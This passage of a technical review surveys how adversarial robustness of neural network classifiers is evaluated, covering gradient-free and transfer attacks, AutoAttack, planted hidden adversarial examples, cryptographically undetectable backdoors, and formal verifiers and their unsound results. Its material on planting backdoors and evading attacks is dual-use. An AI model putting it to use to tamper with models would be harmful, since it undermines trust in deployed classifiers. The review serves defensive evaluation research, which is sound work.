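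A sigmoid with a gain of 10, centred on each switching point, works better. Its slope is about 35 times larger for the nearby unit than for the distant one, so the attack brightens the pixel. The measured accuracy can therefore depend on the substitute, so evaluators should try several.

### Spiking and partly discrete networks

Attacks on spiking networks use a surrogate gradient in place of the true one, and can work well with it. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), FGSM reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 5.92%. The paper's defence adds noise to the units and keeps their potentials away from the threshold. This reduced the number of units near the threshold by 40%. The paper also presents the resulting sparser gradients as evidence for the defence.

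But moving units away from the threshold also weakens the surrogate gradient, as in the defence by Jiang and colleagues. The 2026 paper also tests its defence with APGD, but APGD's step-size rule can't restore a missing surrogate gradient.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that sparse input gradients tend to hinder an attack's optimisation. In the layers it examined, between 29% and 38% of the gradient was zero, while its overall size stayed stable. The paper also claims that sparsity inherently limits adversarial attacks, but its reasoning supports this only for attacks that follow those gradients, because a sparse surrogate gradient does not guarantee any minimum distance between an input and the decision boundary.

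Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, evaluated a partly discrete network more carefully. The defence first classifies a batch of images with an ordinary linear readout. It then averages the features of the images assigned to each class, combines these averages with stored ones, and gives each image the label of the nearest combined average. The first classification is a hard choice, so its true gradient is zero. Wang notes that replacing it with a very steep softmax would make it differentiable but just as bad for an attack.

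BPDA supplies a gradient here, but the forward pass still jumps. One small step can change a label in the first stage and move the class averages, so the gradient from the previous step no longer applies. Wang therefore ran APGD on two smooth substitutes (a version with soft assignments in both passes and the original linear classifier) and tested the resulting inputs on the real network. Wang then ran Square Attack, which needs no gradient, as a separate check.

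An early version of the defence, without the stored averages, had no real robustness. The final version raised measured robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points on four CIFAR-10 networks, for example from 74.1% to 76.4% on the strongest. A somewhat better attack could erase gains this small. Wang designed both the defence and the attack, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

Networks that round their weights or activations to a few levels pose the same difficulty, but no recent evaluation appears to test substitute gradients on them.

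### Searching without gradients

Square Attack is a random search. It recolours a randomly placed square of the image, within the perturbation budget, and keeps the change if the true class's score falls relative to the others. It needs the network's scores but not its weights, and Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 queries per image.

Square Attack can succeed where the gradient is wrong or noisy, but it needs scores that vary with the input. If only the softmax is saturated, using logits as scores solves the problem. But saturated hidden units can make the logits constant too. On the 100-input sigmoid unit with a gain of 100, for example, a random search would almost certainly get the same score from all 5,000 queries, leaving no basis for choosing one change over another.

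Boundary walks avoid this by starting from an input that the network already gives the wrong label, such as a real image of another class. The label-only attack that Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017 takes random steps that bring this input closer to the original and keeps only those that preserve the wrong label. In the 2017 experiment, such a walk could have had the target label from the beginning by starting from any 7 that the saturated network recognised.

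Such an attack can still find the boundary when the network is saturated. Halving the line between the two images 20 times locates the point where the label changes to within a millionth of the line's length. Tiny random changes around that point produce both labels, and the attack can estimate the boundary's direction from which changes produce which label. For the 100-input unit, about 260 random changes are enough to determine the harmful direction for roughly 90% of the inputs. Moving every input in its estimated direction lowers h by 8 per unit of distance, compared with 10 if every direction were correct, so the unit switches at a distance of 0.25, within the budget of 0.3. This calculation doesn't depend on the gain.

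Deep networks are harder because their boundaries curve and images have far more inputs. A walk can take many thousands of queries per image, and it can settle at a point that is only locally closest. It may also follow the boundary it started from and miss a small misclassified pocket near the original image. Trying several starting images reduces this risk but multiplies the number of queries.

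### Transfer from a smooth copy

A transfer attack needs only one query to the target per candidate. Carlini and Wagner showed that transfer attacks also defeat distillation. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and used κ to control how confidently that network misclassified them. Almost all examples transferred between two ordinary networks once κ reached about 20, but transfer to the distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40.

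A higher κ generally requires a larger change to the image, and these attacks had no fixed budget, so the 100% doesn't show how many images are vulnerable to small changes. In a bounded test, the attacker has to project the changed image into the epsilon-ball before trying it on the target.

For a saturated network, the copy used in a transfer attack can be the same network with a lower gain, or a new network trained without the saturation penalty. If the copy's decision boundary differs from the original's, the attack fails, and that failure is weak evidence of robustness. For example, transfer attacks on the adversarially trained thermometer network failed on many images for which an attack using a substitute gradient later succeeded.

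### AutoAttack in 2026

AutoAttack combines several of these methods into a fixed test. It runs APGD once with cross-entropy, then nine times with a targeted version of DLR, once for each of nine wrong classes. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, against nine targets. Each of these 19 runs takes 100 steps, and Square Attack adds 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

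Yu and colleagues call AutoAttack the de facto standard, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences. Croce and Hein intended it as a minimum test for new defences, and later work supports treating it as one. In a 2026 review of the field, Talluri lists the reliability of fixed attack suites as a point of contradiction, because newer attacks have changed the leaderboard's rankings. Talluri also reports that an attack that follows the terms of the margin loss separately beats AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Yu and colleagues say that AutoAttack still substantially overestimates the robustness of ensembles.

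*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds a set of attacks instead of using a fixed selection. Starting with an empty set, it repeatedly chooses the attack and number of steps that improve the result most per extra step. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the resulting ensemble achieved the best result of the attacks compared and used few gradient computations. But the method can only choose from the attacks it is given, so it can't overcome a weakness they all share.

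AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples when hidden units are saturated. APGD and FAB rely on backpropagation through those units, which leaves only Square Attack, and that fails if the scores are constant. All four of AutoAttack's attacks would almost certainly fail on the 100-input unit, although a boundary walk or an attack on a lower-gain copy would succeed. An evaluation of a saturated network therefore needs to add at least a substitute gradient and a boundary walk to AutoAttack.

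Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image instead of reporting only the strongest one. If two attacks each break 300 of 1,000 correctly classified images, and 100 of those images are broken by both, together they break 500. Measured robust accuracy is then 50%, compared with 70% for either attack alone.

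## What would show that no adversarial example exists?

Even if every known attack fails on an image, an adversarial example may still exist, because an attack tests only finitely many points. Suppose an attack has visited a million points in the epsilon-ball and the network labelled them all correctly. Some narrow range of values for one pixel x, from a to a + 2w, then contains none of these points. Three extra ReLUs can produce a spike there:

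s(x) = c · [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)]

The spike is zero outside that range and reaches c · w in the middle. If we subtract it from the true class's logit, the new network has the same outputs and gradients as the old one at every visited point. The same attack therefore takes the same path and fails again, but with a large enough c the new network misclassifies the inputs under the spike.

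Checking every image in the ball would show whether an adversarial example exists, but there are too many to check. For a 28 × 28 image with 256 grey levels, a budget of 0.1 allows at least 26 values for each pixel, which makes more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images. Proving that no adversarial example exists therefore requires a method that covers whole regions of the ball at once.

### Hiding adversarial examples from attacks

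Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to have adversarial examples that strong attacks miss. They wanted to test verifiers, the programs that try to prove no adversarial example exists, on networks where any such proof would certainly be false. The planted examples therefore had to be hard to find, whereas a good attack should find those in the binarisation test.

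They trained 26 small networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units. Each input was a list of 10 to 75 random numbers between −1 and 1. There were two classes, and the perturbation budget was 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, they planted one adversarial example near a corner of the box around each of ten inputs, and left ten more inputs without a planted example.

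The training loss had two parts. One part trained the network to score the wrong class higher than the correct class at each planted point, but only by about 0.01, because a larger gap made the point easier to find. The other part was adversarial training, which made the rest of the ball as robust as possible. Each new round of adversarial training tended to undo earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept training on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds.

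All 260 planted points became adversarial examples. The researchers then attacked each input with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, for a total of five million steps per input. They discarded the 54 inputs for which an attack succeeded and kept the other 206. Because those 206 were selected for the attacks' failure, the informative figure is the failure rate on all 260 inputs, which was 79%.

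These examples probably stayed hidden because the misclassified pockets were too small to find. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from a correctly classified input. Saturation doesn't seem to be the cause, since 29 of the 40 examples planted in sigmoid and tanh networks stayed hidden, about the same share as in the ReLU networks.

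Such networks may be rare in practice. When the researchers kept only the newest perturbations, as ordinary adversarial training does, none of the planted examples stayed hidden. The benchmark proves that an adversarial example can exist even when millions of attack steps fail to find it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in networks that weren't designed to hide one.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

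A cleverer attack might find these pockets, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes networks for which no efficient test would help. A malicious trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer flip any input's label by changing the input slightly. No efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and training data.

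The trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The main proof covers Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a linear classifier on random wave-like functions of the input. The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which follows if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers widely believe these lattice problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on a different hardness assumption.

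Suppose that some training method always produced perfectly robust networks and that a trainer could plant such a backdoor in them. Each backdoored network would have an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored networks from the robust ones. An efficient verifier that never gave a false proof could not prove any backdoored network robust, so it would also have to fail on almost all of the robust networks. Otherwise, its answers could be used to tell the two kinds apart.

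This result requires someone to plant the adversarial examples, so it doesn't imply that ordinary networks contain hidden ones. Its strong guarantee covers only two simple types of model. Goldwasser and colleagues can also backdoor any classifier with digital signatures, but the guarantee for that method applies only to testers who query the network without inspecting it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further. If an attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and the theorem covers reconstructing the rule,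 not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Interval bounds and branching

Verification replaces single points with ranges. The one-layer interval check on sigmoid units was a simple case. A network with two hidden layers shows why intervals alone are often not enough. It has the usual image with pixels u = 0.6 and v = 0.5, the true label A, and these units:

a₁ = ReLU(u − v)
a₂ = ReLU(v − u)
b = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 0.15)
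A's lead = 0.2 − b

At the image, a₁ is 0.1 and the other two units output 0, so A leads by 0.2. Since b is off, the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD started from this image never moves, whatever the budget.

With a budget of 0.1, u lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and v between 0.4 and 0.6. The first column of ranges in the table comes from interval arithmetic on the whole ball. The other two come from splitting the ball according to which pixel is brighter:

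| Quantity | Whole ball | Where u ≥ v | Where u ≤ v |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| a₁ + a₂ − 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.25 | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.15 to −0.05 |
| b | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 |
| A's lead | −0.05 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

Over the entire ball, the lead might be negative, so the check is inconclusive. Interval arithmetic allows for a₁ and a₂ both being at their maximum, although one of them is always zero. Splitting the ball removes this impossible case. The lead is at least 0.05 in both branches, so no adversarial example exists.

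With a budget of 0.13, the bound in the branch where u ≥ v becomes negative, so the verifier also splits on b. Where b is on, the lead is 0.35 − u + v. It is lowest at the corner (0.73, 0.37), where it equals −0.01, so this corner is an adversarial example. PGD from the original image fails in the same way at both budgets, but the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists at the smaller budget and finds one at 0.13.

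The same procedure works for any ReLU network. Once a branch fixes the state of every undecided ReLU, the network is linear there, and linear programming can find the lowest lead exactly. With enough time, branching therefore always gives an answer, but n undecided ReLUs can create up to 2ⁿ branches. Even the 54 undecided ReLUs per image in Xiao and colleagues' stability-trained CIFAR-10 network would allow about 2 × 10¹⁶ branches.

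Practical verifiers avoid most of these branches by using tighter bounds. For example, α,β-CROWN bounds each unit by linear functions instead of fixed numbers, so it can track how units depend on each other. It adjusts the slopes of these functions by gradient ascent and discards a branch as soon as the bound rules out an adversarial example there.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

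No tighter bound is likely to make verification fast for every network, because a verifier could then solve 3-SAT quickly. This problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three conditions. A single ReLU can represent a clause. If 1 means true and 0 means false, then

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

is 1 when the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up these outputs over all clauses and use further ReLUs to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Finding an input for which the sum is zero then means solving the formula. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time.

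Individual cases can still be easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 100 such formulas with up to 100 variables each. Four of the competing tools solved all of them.

### Bounding sigmoids

A sigmoid is never exactly linear, so fixing a state doesn't remove the difficulty. A verifier instead encloses the curve between two straight lines. If h can range from −5 to 5, for example, then

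0.366 + 0.125h ≤ sigmoid(h) ≤ 0.634 + 0.125h

The lines are 0.27 apart, while plain interval bounds would run from 0.007 to 0.993. The verifier can split the range of h and draw tighter lines in each part. Repeated splitting brings the bounds as close to the curve as needed, but if the lead is exactly zero, the splitting could continue indefinitely.

Saturation can make this easier or harder. Even interval bounds are tight for a unit that stays on one flat part, as in the one-layer check. But if the unit might cross to the other flat part, saturation makes the bounds looser. For example, multiplying the weights by 10 can widen a unit's input range from [−5, 5] to [−50, 50], and the best parallel lines bounding its output are then 0.82 apart.

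Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that networks with sigmoid or tanh units are harder to verify in practice too. For inputs without a planted example, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 45% with a one-convolution ReLU network, 10% with sigmoid units in the same layers, and none with tanh units. However, the ReLU figure also includes tests at the larger budget.

### How far attacks are from the exact answer

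On small networks, verification can measure how many adversarial examples an attack misses. For the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained for stability, it showed that PGD had overestimated robust accuracy by about 0.8 points on MNIST and by 4.0 to 6.5 points on CIFAR-10.

The 2026 competition allows a broader comparison. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample with PGD and then tries a quick proof. A counterexample is any allowed input that violates the required property. If that property is robustness, it is an adversarial example. The table compares SuperSimple's results with the most counterexamples any tool found:

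| Benchmark | Counterexamples found by the best tool | Found by SuperSimple's PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 662 | 662 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 | 29 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 47 | 38 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifiers | 39 | 35 |
| SoundnessBench, 2026 version | 45 | 0 |

The best tools settled every case in the first three benchmarks, so the middle column is exact for those. PGD found every counterexample for the sentence and malware classifiers but missed 19% for ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs. It found none on SoundnessBench, where the α,β-CROWN team had planted counterexamples designed to evade it. With PGD alone, all 60 SoundnessBench cases would have looked safe, but the verifiers proved only 14 of them safe.

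These rates don't carry over to ordinary networks, because benchmark designers often choose cases that are difficult. But they show that the size of the gap depends heavily on the network. With the same settings, PGD may find everything on one benchmark and nothing on another.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven verification tools finished the contest, with α,β-CROWN in first place. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second.

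The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
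| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained to be provably robust | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its cases allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, and 77 of their cases remained unresolved within the limit of 100 seconds each. The traffic-sign networks come closest to an extreme form of saturation because they reduce values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any of these networks robust.

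### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Even if its method is sound, a bug in the program can produce a false proof. Zhou and colleagues found false proofs from three established verifiers on their original benchmark. An older version of the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 19 of the 20 transformer cases and all ten cases for one of the tanh networks, although each of these cases had a planted adversarial example. Its developers suspected the interaction with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

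The other two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both used a software library that handled this layer correctly only when the averaging window moved by its own width. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that two verifiers may agree because they share a mistake.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 1,135 penalties in the main track. Agate received 955 of them, which its developer blamed on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94, including eight on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN received one, also on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck and PyRAT received none. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't measure how often a claimed proof was wrong.

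A verifier can also be unsound without being penalised. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer cases and received full points, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which PGD found an adversarial example, so no tool had a counterexample to challenge ACT's claims. In 2023, Marabou received a perfect score on a vision-transformer benchmark, and its results turned out to be unsound. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition had no way to check them. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

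### Proofs in real numbers and networks in floating point

Even a correct proof may concern a slightly different network. Most verification methods assume exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. A classifier with a single pixel x = 0.6 and a budget of 0.2 shows how this can matter. Suppose that A's lead is

ReLU(x + 8,388,608) − 8,388,608 − 0.3

In exact arithmetic, the large numbers cancel and the lead is x − 0.3. This is at least 0.1 throughout the ball, so a verifier can prove that no adversarial example exists. But 32-bit floating-point numbers between 8,388,608 and 16,777,216 are 1 apart, so the computer rounds x to the nearest whole number when it adds the constant. At x = 0.6 the computed lead is 0.7, but at x = 0.4 it is −0.3 and the label becomes B. The deployed network therefore has an adversarial example, despite the proof for exact arithmetic. PGD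 would find it here, because backpropagation still returns a slope of 1, which leads the attack to darken the pixel.

Ordinary networks don't usually contain such extreme constants, so rounding matters mainly when the proved lead is tiny. A verifier can account for rounding by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, and by including the network's own rounding errors. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness in the 2026 report, but only for calculations on a CPU.

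The competition has had this problem in its own scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the rules could then count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other returned a counterexample just outside the allowed region.

In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers computed its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Some of the 45 counterexamples on SoundnessBench may be borderline cases like this. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still stop being one on another implementation of the same network.
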